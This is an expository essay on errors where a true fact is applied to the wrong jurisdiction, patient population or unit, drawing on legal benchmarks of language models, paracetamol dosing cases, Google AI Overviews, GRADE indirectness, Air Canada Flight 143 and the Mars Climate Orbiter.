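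There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The filter that required three models to agree must have removed many questions that models find hard. Choosing the right conclusion from several options is also easier than writing it without them. China, California and Germany all have large bodies of published law. Weaker models did much worse on some places than on others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.1% on China, 85.7% on California and 72.7% on Germany, and the small Qwen3-8B scored 94.8%, 89.6% and 57.1%. A person who tells a small model that the question is about German law could still get the wrong rule about two times in five.

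The sources were less reliable than the conclusions. Yang and colleagues also scored how closely each model's citations matched the reference list, deducting points for missing and extra sources. On questions about a named jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 scored 60.0 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.1, although their conclusions were almost always correct. Some of the extra citations may have been valid alternatives. Even so, a person who names the jurisdiction may find more problems in the citations than in the answer.

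CrossLex always gives the model the relevant jurisdictions, but a tenant asking about a deposit often doesn't name one. A model could score 100% on all three tasks and still give that tenant California's deadline, because none of the tasks tests which jurisdiction a model assumes when the question doesn't name one, or whether it asks the user for one.

### Errors that a lookup would catch

When the asker does name the place, a different error becomes more prominent, in which the model cites the right place's law but describes it wrongly. In the earlier notation, F is false on S. Looking up the law is a good way to find this error.

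Curran and colleagues measured such errors in late 2024. They took 100 legal problems from the discussion site Reddit, removed anything that identified a place, and set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to answer each version, cite a law and summarize it, which produced 900 responses. Two lawyers found each law online and compared it with the summary.

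| Place named in the prompt | Responses with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Only 0.5% of the models' responses cited a law that did not exist. Usually the error was a real law with the wrong section number or an inaccurate summary. When asked what happens if a defendant in Sydney flees before trial, one model cited section 176(1) of the Crimes (Administration of Sentences) Act 1999 as the power to issue an arrest warrant. The Act is a real New South Wales law, but anyone who opened that section would see that it lets offenders whose parole has been revoked apply to the Supreme Court.

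In Australia, responses that cited state law contained errors much more often than those that cited national law. All 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales contained an error, compared with 39% of those that cited the federal Fair Work Act. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about the law of smaller places because people write less about it online, but they did not test this.

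The lawyers mainly compared each summary with the cited provision. They also checked that the answer addressed the question and that the summary seemed to support the answer. They did not directly judge whether the answer was right for the person in the story. An accurate summary of a rule for another kind of tenancy could therefore have passed, so these rates are a poor measure of mismatches.

They do suggest that evaluators who rely on lookup may favor answers about the wrong place. Many people in Sydney might ask about their tenancies without saying where they live, and a model might answer some of them with California law and others with New South Wales law. If the model is more accurate on California law, more of its California answers will pass a lookup. An evaluator who cannot see where the askers live will then approve accurate answers about California and reject many flawed answers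 about New South Wales.

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, found an even larger difference in accuracy between two data protection laws. The study asked three free models which article of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law, governed a matter. The models named the correct article for 94% to 100% of the direct questions about the GDPR and for 7% to 40% of those about the Saudi law. Usage limits cut the study to 372 of 720 planned responses, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference.

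Alrajeh tested whether the models filled gaps in their knowledge of Saudi law with European law by asking about rights that exist in the GDPR but not in the Saudi law, such as the right to move one's data to another company. None of 15 answers gave the European article number. When the models were wrong, they cited another article of the Saudi law. On questions that had an answer, 40 percent of the wrong citations were within three articles of the correct number. Alrajeh notes that this makes the errors harder for a non-expert to spot, since a Saudi article number looks plausible. But a reader who opens the cited article will find that it covers something else.

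One group of errors in the study comes closer to a mismatch. Saudi Arabia's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches is in the regulations that implement the law, not in the law itself. When asked which article of the law sets deadlines of this kind, the models named an article in six of nine responses. Someone who searched for "Saudi Arabia data breach 72 hours" would find that the deadline is real and might never open the article. The mistake may be harmless for a company that only needs to know how quickly to report a breach, but it matters to a lawyer who has to cite the source of the duty.

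### The right country and the wrong rule

Professional research tools search a legal database before they answer, which was supposed to prevent many of these problems. Magesh and colleagues tested three of them between March and May 2024, along with GPT-4 without a database. Of their 202 questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. One was whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes it hard to commute. Error rates were slightly higher on these 70 questions than on general ones.

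The researchers attributed some of the false or wrongly sourced answers to "inapplicable authority", meaning a source from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or one that a later court had overruled. It contributed to 38% of such answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Since these tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of all questions, inapplicable sources affected roughly 6% to 8% of all their answers. Part of that share comes from overruled cases, which are a problem of date. The companies have since changed their products, so the figures describe only the tools as they were in 2024.

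The likely cause remains, though. Legal texts on different subjects can be worded so alike that a search returns the wrong one. Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in the tax court when asked about certain deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004. Both are federal law, so naming the country would not have helped. Magesh and colleagues add that a model's training data may cover a general rule far more than its exception, so the model may follow the general rule even when the search has found the exception.

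The tools also sometimes confused the ranks of courts. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. It also attributed a ruling by a small panel of Ninth Circuit judges to the larger panel of that court that had overruled it. A reader who looked up the Ninth Circuit ruling would have found it, but would have had to read on to learn that it had been overruled.

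Special rules are harder still, because the country, the court and the area of law can all be right. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) studied decisions of French civil courts. They built 1,015 pairs, each matching a passage from a decision with an article of the Civil Code, and asked whether the court had applied the article without naming it. Three lawyers labeled the pairs. The best program, which combined four language models, produced 66 false positives. In 28 of these, the area of law was right but the rule was wrong, sometimes because the article was only related to the correct one and sometimes because a special set of rules replaced the general article. In most of the others, a party or a contract used the words of the statute but the court did not apply it.

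In one of the 28, a court wrote that a copy of a loan offer was only "a beginning of proof in writing". The phrase comes from article 1361 of the Civil Code, and the program predicted with 87% confidence that the court had applied that article. But the case concerned consumer credit, which has its own code with its own rules on proof. A lookup would confirm that article 1361 exists, is French law, deals with written proof and contains those words, but it would not show whether the article governs a consumer loan.

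The lawyers also found such questions difficult. On the loan, one thought the court had applied article 1361, another thought consumer law displaced it, and the third had to decide. Across all the pairs, the first two lawyers agreed 66.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed on 17 of the 28 pairs in which the program chose the wrong rule.

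Ordinary legal questions probably produce less disagreement than this. Floro and colleagues deliberately made the sample hard by keeping only pairs that another model had already judged to be matches. Many of the disputes were about whether the court was applying a rule or just recounting the facts. The lawyers also had to work out what a court had done, not advise a client. Still, they disagreed even though they were trained in French law and had both the passage and the article in front of them. When a single evaluator marks a rule as applicable, another lawyer may disagree, so it is worth asking a second evaluator on questions about special rules.

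## Population: medical facts about other patients

A parent whose two-year-old has a fever asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) to give. The chatbot replies that the dose is 1,000 mg every six hours, up to 4,000 mg a day. These figures are right for most adults, but a child of 12 kg should get less than a fifth of the adult dose, and an overdose can destroy the liver.

### An adult dose for a 12 kg child

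FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the US drug regulator's label for an intravenous form of paracetamol, sets children's doses by weight:

| | Adult of 50 kg or more | Child of 12 kg, aged 2 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Dose every six hours | 1,000 mg | 15 mg/kg × 12 kg = 180 mg |
| Daily maximum | 4,000 mg | 75 mg/kg × 12 kg = 900 mg |

One adult dose is about 5.6 times the child's dose (1,000 ÷ 180) and more than the child may have in a day.

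A parent at home would use a liquid, but the dose is the same. A product leaflet from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, lists 7.5 ml for children aged two to four. Boots (2025) sells a children's suspension with 120 mg in every 5 ml, so 7.5 ml contains 180 mg.

Someone who checks the chatbot's reply by searching for "paracetamol 1,000 mg every 6 hours" can find that dose in an official label, next to the same daily maximum. The child's dose is a few lines further down, under its own heading, but a checker who has only the reply doesn't know that the patient is two and has no reason to look for it.

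This mismatch is easier to notice than most. Nearly everyone knows that children take smaller doses, and 1,000 mg of the Boots suspension would fill more than eight 5 ml spoons, which is another clue. Hospital staff don't get that clue with the intravenous form, because each vial holds exactly 1,000 mg. According to the label, staff should move any smaller dose into a separate container first, so that a small patient doesn't receive the whole vial.

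### Which details of the patient matter

Age and weight are only two of the details on which a medical fact can depend. The same label makes several others relevant:

| Detail | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|
| Kidney function | Severe impairment may call for longer gaps between doses and a lower daily total |
| Stage of liver disease | Severe disease rules the drug out, and milder disease calls for caution |
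| Other medicines | Paracetamol from any other product counts toward the daily maximum |
| Existing treatment | Long-term use of 4,000 mg a day by mouth has affected blood clotting in some people who take warfarin |
| Pregnancy | Studies of oral use found no clear link with birth defects but cannot rule out a risk |

A 70 kg adult with severe kidney disease could read the adult dose, confirm that it applies to people over 50 kg, and still take too much.

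Medicine also differs from law in what the asker can be expected to know. A tenant knows where the apartment is, even if they don't realize that it matters. But patients may not know how well their kidneys work until they have a blood test, and even their weight may be unavailable when someone needs it.

*Jacqueline Green* (Whitting, 2025), a coroner's report to a hospital in Bedford, England, describes a death that followed from a doctor's lack of information about a patient. Green, who was 72, arrived in August 2023 weak, dehydrated and very thin. Late that evening, nurses asked a junior doctor to prescribe paracetamol. The doctor had not seen her, had no access to her records and didn't know that she weighed less than 50 kg. The doctor prescribed 1,000 mg four times a day.

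Green weighed 33.6 kg, so 4,000 mg a day was about 119 mg per kilogram. The daily limit for small adults on the American intravenous label is 75 mg per kilogram. Green died of liver failure five days after she arrived.

The doctor did not have her weight. The nurses estimated it at 44 kg the next day, which was far too high but still under 50 kg, yet they kept giving the full dose until the evening after that. The coroner could find no explanation for this. The hospital's software now blocks a prescription until someone enters a weight. Whitting objected that it still accepts an estimate and doesn't appear to warn staff about paracetamol for patients under 50 kg.

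### Liver test ranges in Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, answered the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, experts warned that severely ill people could wrongly think their results were normal and miss follow-up appointments. Google then removed the summaries for that search and for a similar one about "liver function tests".

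A Google spokesperson said the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate" and was supported by good websites. The spokesperson didn't specify whether the liver ranges were among those instances. If they were, Google and its critics could both be right, because the clinicians, as the spokesperson described it, checked whether the information was accurate and had good sources, while the critics were asking whether the ranges suited the person reading them.

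Health New Zealand's *Understanding your liver function results* says that normal ranges can vary with gender, age group, pregnancy and underlying health conditions. It doesn't list ethnicity or nationality, so it overlaps with the Guardian's list only on age and sex. It adds that even the ranges printed on a patient's own results may not be exactly right for them. A better website would not have solved the problem, because a search for "normal range for liver blood tests" includes nothing about the patient, and any single set of numbers is based on a default patient.

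Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, separately criticised the summaries for failing to warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. This omission would mislead even a reader whom the ranges fitted. She also warned that other search wordings might still produce misleading summaries, and searches such as "lft reference range" did still bring up AI Overviews.

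The same investigation included a similar-looking example that is probably a different error. An AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Search Engine Journal quotes Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK, who called this "completely incorrect" and said it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. The general public is often advised to eat less fat, so the summary may have begun with a true fact about other people. But it named pancreatic cancer patients, which made it a false statement about the right group. A reader could discover that error by searching for dietary advice on pancreatic cancer, whereas a search for "normal ALT range" would tend to confirm a range meant for someone else.

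### How often AI systems make this error

Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, use the term *contextual error* for medical AI output that looks appropriate given the patient's record but is flawed because context is missing or misunderstood. The term covers more than facts about the wrong population. In one of their scenarios, a patient with severe symptoms has not followed up on a referral to a cancer specialist, and a clinician reminds the patient to make an appointment. The advice suits the disease, but the patient may be unable to follow it because they live far from the clinic or cannot take time off work.

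Li and colleagues suggest two common causes. Models trained in one hospital, region or population often do worse in another, and many models learn from general literature and exam-style questions that are simpler than real care. Their article is a perspective arguing for a direction of research. They name the error but present no measurements, so the article doesn't show how common it is.

*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the problem, using prescriptions for children. The researchers wrote 60 cases, put one medication error into half of them, and asked GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, in English and in Arabic, whether each case contained an error. They report accuracy from 53.3% to 93.3%, but those extremes come from groups of only 15 cases. GPT-5 got 8 of 15 respiratory cases right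 in Arabic, and the best scores were 14 out of 15. Across all 60 cases, accuracy ran from 73.3% for Gemini in Arabic to 86.7% for Copilot in English, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The researchers sorted the 30 errors into 12 wrong doses, 8 wrong frequencies and 10 wrong drugs. The study doesn't show how many of these came from facts about other patients and how many were plain mistakes. In at least one case, the drug clearly didn't fit the patient. A ten-year-old with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder received Ritalin, a stimulant often used for that condition, but he also had a heart-rhythm disorder that makes stimulants dangerous. All four models detected this error in both languages.

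They were worse at recognizing correct prescriptions. In English, the models reported errors in 20% to 37% of the cases that had none. The researchers considered a four-month course of tuberculosis drugs correct for a 13-year-old girl, but only one of eight responses accepted it. An evaluator who relied on such a model to find mismatches would also reject a lot of sound advice.

The models have changed since these tests in August 2025, but the tests' design is a bigger limitation for estimating how often mismatches occur. Every case included complete information about the child, and the prompt asked the model to look for an error. A parent who asks about a fever may not give complete information or ask the model to look for errors.

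### Indirectness in the GRADE system

Doctors had to judge whether evidence about some patients applied to others long before chatbots existed. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating medical evidence, has a formal step for this. Guideline writers who use it describe their question in four parts:

- the population
- the intervention
- the comparator, meaning whatever the intervention competes with
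- the outcome

They then compare the question with the existing studies. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines *indirectness* as a mismatch between the two in any of the four parts. If the difference is likely to change the size of the effect substantially, the writers lower their certainty in the evidence (high, moderate, low or very low) by one level, or sometimes two. Even a flawless trial can therefore provide only low certainty about a patient who differs from its participants.

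One of their examples shows how a single result can be direct evidence for one asker and indirect for another. In a trial of more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, researchers invited some to have a colonoscopy, and many of those invited never went. The invitation reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. A health minister considering a screening program needs that figure, but a patient who asks "what will happen if I have a colonoscopy?" needs the effect of the procedure itself. A separate analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% reduction for people who attend, or about 6 cases per 1,000, although that analysis has a greater risk of bias. A chatbot that gave the patient the 18% figure would cite a real trial accurately but understate the likely benefit.

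Comparators and outcomes can mislead in the same way. Eight trials compared newer antipsychotic drugs with haloperidol at 20 mg a day, well above the recommended dose, which made the new drugs' side effects look better. Trials of two procedures for a narrowed heart valve measured the valve's area after 30 months, but patients want to know whether they will have symptoms years later.

Of the four parts, population is the least likely to justify lower certainty. Guyatt and colleagues explain that a treatment's relative effect, such as "cuts the risk by a quarter", is usually similar across groups. This might seem to make population a minor source of mismatches. But many medical facts that people ask about are not relative effects. The number of people a drug helps also depends on how much risk they began with:

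absolute reduction = starting risk × relative reduction.

Suppose a drug cuts the risk of stroke by a quarter in everyone. It prevents 5 strokes per 100 people among those with a 20% risk, but only 5 per 1,000 among those with a 2% risk. The relative reduction is the same in both groups, but applying the first group's absolute reduction to the second would overstate the benefit tenfold. Doses and normal ranges can also differ between populations. The chatbot could correctly tell the parent that paracetamol lowers fever in both adults and children, and still get the dose badly wrong.

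### When adult evidence does apply to children

Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, points out that a large share of prescribing for children is off-label (outside the uses a regulator has approved), with doses extrapolated from adult research. If every use of adult evidence for a child were a mismatch, much of pediatrics would be mistaken.

The scope of a medical fact is the range of patients for whom it holds, which can be wider than the range that researchers have studied. Someone who applies evidence from adults to a child needs a reason to think the child falls within that scope.

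Trials in adults showed that paracetamol relieves pain. Researchers then measured total exposure to the drug in the blood over six hours, which averaged 43 units in adults who received 1,000 mg and 38 in children who received 15 mg/kg. On the drug's label, the adult trials, these measurements and safety data from 483 young patients together support its use for pain from the age of two. The finding that this level of exposure relieves pain carries over from adults to children, but the 1,000 mg dose does not, because the two groups reach similar exposure only by taking different doses.

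The extrapolation failed below the age of two. In a trial of 198 patients who all received an opioid for pain, those also given paracetamol needed as much extra opioid as those given a placebo. The label therefore doesn't recommend paracetamol for pain at that age, but it still does for fever. A reader who knows only that the label covers infants could easily miss that distinction.

Ignoring adult evidence can also be a mistake. Guyatt and colleagues criticize guideline panels that declare there is no evidence for a treatment in children when adult trials exist. They describe a guideline on pancreatitis in children whose writers found very little research on antibiotics at that age. The writers searched for adult studies, based their recommendation on them and described the evidence as limited. They said openly that they were applying adult findings to children, so a reader could disagree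 with that step. An evaluator should treat an answer that does the same quite differently from one that presents an adult finding as though it came from children.

### Patients who belong to several groups

Even a healthy child belongs to both an age group and a weight group, and the two can call for different doses. The UK leaflet sets the dose by age, so every child between two and four gets 180 mg. That is 15 mg/kg for a child of 12 kg but about 11 mg/kg for one of 16 kg. *Paracetamol* (2011), a notice from the UK regulator, explains that the earlier age bands were wider and let parents choose between 5 and 10 ml, so a light child given the larger amount could get more than they needed. The regulator narrowed the bands and set a single dose for each, which brought doses based on age closer to those based on weight.

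Some drug labels specify how a patient's characteristics combine to determine the dose. Apixaban, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, is usually taken at 5 mg twice a day. Xu reports that the dose falls to 2.5 mg for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL, which suggests weaker kidneys. A 79-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg and has normal creatinine meets one criterion and takes 5 mg. When she turns 80, she meets two, and the correct dose drops to 2.5 mg. The 5 mg answer that was right a week earlier is now wrong for her, although neither her health nor the rule has changed.

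Often no rule settles which group's statistics apply to a patient. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem*. Suppose a doctor wants to know how likely a standard dose of paracetamol is to harm a particular woman. She is an adult, but she is also 83, weighs 40 kg and has been eating very little. The rate of harm may differ in each of these groups, and the doctor cannot tell from the rates alone which one applies to her. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. But a narrower group usually contains fewer people to learn from, and a group defined by everything about her would contain only her.

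Narrowing an answer to fit the patient also helps only if the details used are medically relevant. Li and colleagues warn about the opposite error, in which a system scores similar patients differently because of demographic attributes that are clinically irrelevant to the result. An answer that adjusts for every detail the patient mentions may be worse than one that ignores most of them.

The woman in the example is a real patient, called Dora in *Unintentional paracetamol overdose in adult inpatients with low bodyweight*. The report is by HSIB, which investigated patient safety in England at the time. Dora went into hospital in January 2020 after a fall, and a doctor prescribed 1,000 mg of paracetamol four times a day, by mouth or by drip. Staff first weighed her 12 days later, when she was 40.5 kg. She died in February, and a coroner concluded that the prescription was too high and had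 contributed to her death.

HSIB found that official guidance on patients like her was inconsistent. The British National Formulary, a standard prescribing reference, reduced the intravenous dose for adults under 50 kg but gave no reduced oral dose. It left the oral dose to clinical judgment and warned that such patients may be at greater risk. The MHRA had concluded that low weight alone is not a reason to reduce the oral dose. In August 2020 Clarity Informatics, a company that writes guidance for family doctors, acknowledged this but suggested reduced oral doses. It later withdrew the suggested figures. A scientific review that HSIB quotes found no good evidence for a lower oral dose but described the difference between the oral and intravenous advice as illogical.

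Dora's prescription allowed paracetamol by mouth or by drip, so two different pieces of advice applied to the same line on her chart. Reichenbach's rule doesn't resolve the conflict, because there is too little data on the narrow group, small adults who take paracetamol by mouth. A doctor has to borrow data from another group, either all adults or small adults on a drip, and the dose depends on which group the doctor chooses.

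Evaluators who look up the guidance can therefore find support for opposing verdicts. If a chatbot told a healthy adult of 47 kg to take 1,000 mg by mouth, one evaluator could cite the MHRA and pass the answer, and another could fail it by citing Whitting, who wrote that the daily regimen given to Green suited only patients over 50 kg. Since neither would be careless, it would be fairer to record that the guidance conflicts than to mark the answer as a mismatch.

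The disagreement concerns only people whose sole risk factor is low weight. The MHRA also advised doctors to consider a lower dose for patients with other conditions that make liver damage more likely, and the Formulary's list of cautions includes chronic malnutrition and long-term use. Dora was eating and drinking very little by her second week in hospital, and she had been prescribed a painkiller containing paracetamol for several years. Her doctors probably had reason to consider a lower dose on either body's advice.

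## Units: the right number on the wrong scale

American laboratories usually report blood glucose in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), while British ones use millimoles per liter (mmol/L). A patient who moves from Boston to London can convert a result by dividing it by 18, so 100 mg/dL becomes about 5.6 mmol/L. California's 21-day deadline can't be converted into New York's 14-day deadline this way. With units, the underlying fact is usually right for the asker, and the error comes from a unit that someone left out or misread.

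In the earlier notation, F might be "fasting glucose should be below 100", and S is the set of readings in mg/dL. Adding "mg/dL" to the sentence makes it usable by anyone who can convert units, whereas adding "in California" to a deadline still doesn't tell a New Yorker which deadline applies to them.

### Four kinds of unit mismatch

| Kind | Example | Ratio between the two readings |
|---|---|---|
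| Missing unit | A weight of "26.5", in pounds or kilograms | 2.2 |
| One name for two units | A gallon, imperial or US | 1.2 |
| Two national scales | Blood glucose in mg/dL or mmol/L | 18 |
| Two concentrations of one drug | Paracetamol as drops or syrup | Up to 5 |

Stating the unit doesn't help if its name has two meanings. A car that gets 50 miles to the gallon in a British review gets about 42 in an American one, because the imperial gallon is larger. Both figures are ordinary for a car, so an American reader has little reason to suspect the British one.

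Concentrations differ from the other kinds because no fixed factor converts one product into another, so the reader has to find the strength on the bottle. The 7.5 ml dose for a two-year-old assumes a syrup with 120 mg in every 5 ml, but *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* warns that paracetamol drops may be five times as concentrated. At that strength, 7.5 ml would contain 900 mg, which is the most a 12 kg child should have in a whole day.

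The same article describes a more dangerous case. A child being resuscitated may receive either 0.1 ml per kilogram of 1:10,000 adrenaline into a vein or 0.01 ml per kilogram of 1:1,000 adrenaline into a muscle. Both doses contain the same amount of drug. Drawing up the larger volume from the stronger solution gives ten times too much, which can be fatal.

### A glucose result and a threshold

Suppose a woman has an American laboratory report that lists her fasting glucose as 100. She asks a chatbot at what level doctors diagnose diabetes, and it replies "7.0 or above". This is correct in mmol/L, but her report uses mg/dL, in which the threshold is 126. Her result is below that, but if she compares the numbers without converting them, she will think it is about 14 times the threshold.

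A search for "fasting glucose 7.0 diabetes" will confirm the threshold. A search for "fasting glucose 100" will bring up American pages that put 100 mg/dL at the bottom of the range for prediabetes. Both numbers are correct, but neither search compares their units. She has a better chance of catching this error than the tenant had, because medical pages nearly always print the unit next to the number, while a legal page may name the state only once.

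The opposite confusion is more dangerous. Suppose a British man with diabetes sees 15 on his meter and asks when blood sugar is too low. The answer "below 70" is correct in mg/dL, but his meter reads in mmol/L, and 15 mmol/L is about 270 mg/dL. He might eat something sweet when his blood sugar is already far too high.

### A child's weight in pounds

A toddler weighs 26.5 lb, or 12 kg. The parent types "26.5" into a chatbot, which takes the number as kilograms and applies the usual 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram:

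- correct dose: 15 × 12.0 = 180 mg
- dose after the error: 15 × 26.5 = 397.5, or about 398 mg

Four doses a day would come to about 1,590 mg, against a daily maximum of 900 mg.

| What the checker looks up | What comes back |
|---|---|
| 15 mg/kg every six hours | The dose on an official label |
| 15 × 26.5 | 397.5, from any calculator |
| 398 mg for a child of 26.5 kg | A normal dose for that weight |

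All three results are right. A weight of 26.5 kg is common at about age eight, so the chatbot has in effect given a toddler an older child's dose. A checker who knew the patient was two could catch the error without looking anything up, because hardly any two-year-olds weigh that much.

### Air Canada Flight 143

On July 23, 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel on its way from Ottawa to Edmonton because the people who had worked out the fuel load mistook pounds for kilograms. The fuel gauges were blank, so the crew and mechanics in Montreal had measured the depth of fuel in the tanks and calculated its weight by hand. Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, reconstructed their probable arithmetic:

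| Step | What they calculated | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already on board | 7,682 liters | 7,682 liters |
| Its weight | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 "kg" | 6,180 kg |
| Weight to add, to reach 22,300 kg | 8,703 "kg" | 16,120 kg |
| Volume to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,916 liters | 20,036 liters |

The factor 1.77 is the weight of a liter of jet fuel in pounds. It was correct for most of Air Canada's planes, but the new 767s used kilograms, for which the factor is about 0.8. The fueling companies supplied the same number for every plane and called it "specific gravity", with no unit. Anyone who checked 1.77 against the companies' figures for that day would have found that it matched.

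The captain checked the calculation with his flight computer, a kind of circular slide rule, and found it "mathematically accurate". The multiplication was correct, but it used the wrong unit.

The captain also asked for a second measurement in Ottawa. A mechanic reported 11,430 liters, the fueler supplied a factor of 1.78, and the captain got more than 20,000. He accepted this because it was about what he expected after the short flight from Montreal, but the plane held only about 9,200 kg. The new measurement could have revealed a leak or a misread measuring stick, but not the wrong unit, because the captain used the same kind of conversion factor again.

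A different captain had done the same calculation correctly in Edmonton that morning, for the same plane. He knew from experience that the factor should be around 0.8. One of the mechanics in Montreal also thought he should roughly halve his result to get kilograms, but he gave up on the calculation and left the others to finish it. The plane glided to a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone survived.

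### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The specification for the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigation files called for newton-seconds as the unit for the push from the spacecraft's small thrusters. The ground software used pound-seconds, but the navigators assumed that it followed the specification. NASA lost contact with the spacecraft in September 1999.

A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each thruster firing by that factor. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), they had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars, but later calculations put the closest approach at 57 km. The spacecraft could not survive below about 80 km.

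The official document here gave the unit as newton-seconds, whereas the number on Flight 143 came without a unit. This made a lookup more misleading, because it would have confirmed the wrong unit. Someone had to test the software or compare its output with other data to discover that the files used a different one. The board found no sign that anyone had tested this software from end to end, and NASA (2009) later wrote that verification had not confirmed that the software met its requirements.

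The navigators noticed a problem in April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the files. But they measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion toward or away from Earth. The thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that direction, which hid most of the error. The team discussed the discrepancy by email but didn't file a formal report.

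The spacecraft also calculated its own changes in velocity, correctly and in metric units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators learned this only long after launch. The board thought that an early comparison of these figures with the tracking data might have revealed the error.

### When the size of a number reveals the error

A wrong unit is easy to spot if it produces an impossible number. Suppose the normal values of some quantity run from *l* to *h*, and the wrong unit multiplies the true value by *k*. The wrong number can still look normal only if

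h / l ≥ k.

A units error that changes a value by a large factor therefore tends to be noticeable, but an error of about a factor of two can be missed wherever normal values vary by more than that. The ranges below are rough.

| Quantity | Normal range | h / l | k | Can the error hide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose on a home meter, mmol/L | 3 to 20 | 6.7 | 18 | No |
| Weight of a child of any age, kg | 3 to 60 | 20 | 2.2 | Yes |
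| Weight of a two-year-old, kg | 10 to 15 | 1.5 | 2.2 | No |
| Miles per gallon of a car | 20 to 60 | 3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Weight of a liter of jet fuel, kg | 0.78 to 0.84 | 1.1 | 2.2 | No |

The two rows on children's weights show why it helps to know the case. The factor is the same, but knowing the patient's age narrows the range of plausible weights enough to make the error obvious. An evaluator who sees only "26.5 kg" and "398 mg" can't check them against the patient's age.

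Flight 143 fits the same pattern. A total of 13,597 kg was a believable amount of fuel for a 767, but the fuel's specific gravity, its density relative to water, could not have been 1.77, because jet fuel is lighter than water. Air Canada's flight manual listed it as 0.80. The error could therefore be seen only in the factor, but the captain checked the total.

An impossible number helps readers spot a unit error only if they know what is normal. Nobody with a true glucose of 100 mmol/L could be well enough to use a home meter, but a patient seeing their first test result may not know that.

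### Evidence from hospitals

Busy hospital staff sometimes miss even a dose that is ten times too large. *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* cites research in which one in 32 prescriptions in a pediatric emergency department contained a tenfold dosing error. Misplaced decimal points can cause such errors as easily as confused units can, so the figure is weak evidence of how common unit errors are.

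*A validation of newly developed weight estimating tape for Korean pediatric patients* reports that weight-related errors account for more than 30% of dosing errors in children. That figure covers every kind of weight error, including bad estimates and typing mistakes as well as pounds entered as kilograms. The share due to unit errors could be small, though the arithmetic above suggests that staff would overlook many of them and so never report them.

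### Unit errors in language models

Some of these errors begin with the model's choice of unit. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models with questions about distances, food prices and national incomes that didn't specify a unit. For distances and food prices, the models mostly followed the place in the question. They gave distances between German cities in kilometers every time, and distances between American cities in miles 73% of the time. For national incomes, they used US dollars 80% of the time and the local currency only 17%. The default for distances suits locals better than visitors. An American planning a trip around Germany will get kilometers, and could misread the distance if the answer omits the unit or the traveler overlooks it.

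Models often gave worse answers when asked for a different unit. Bui and colleagues scored each model on how close its estimates came to the true figures, with 100 as a perfect score. On food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 for prices per kilogram and 29 for prices per pound. Reasoning step by step removed most of this gap for the largest models, so the weakness was mainly in converting units without writing out the steps.

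*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested conversion more directly by rewriting problems in equivalent units, such as 200 cm for 2 m. Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9%. The other four systems lost at most 2.6 percentage points, and three of them lost nothing. Of Mistral's roughly 300 wrong answers to the rewritten problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. Errors of that size are easier to notice than those caused by confusing pounds with kilograms.

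Models may have more trouble comparing a quantity with a threshold. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, and accuracy fell when the two were close. The models seemed to weigh the numbers and the units separately rather than simply converting both quantities to one scale. Interpreting a patient's result that is just under a limit requires this kind of comparison.

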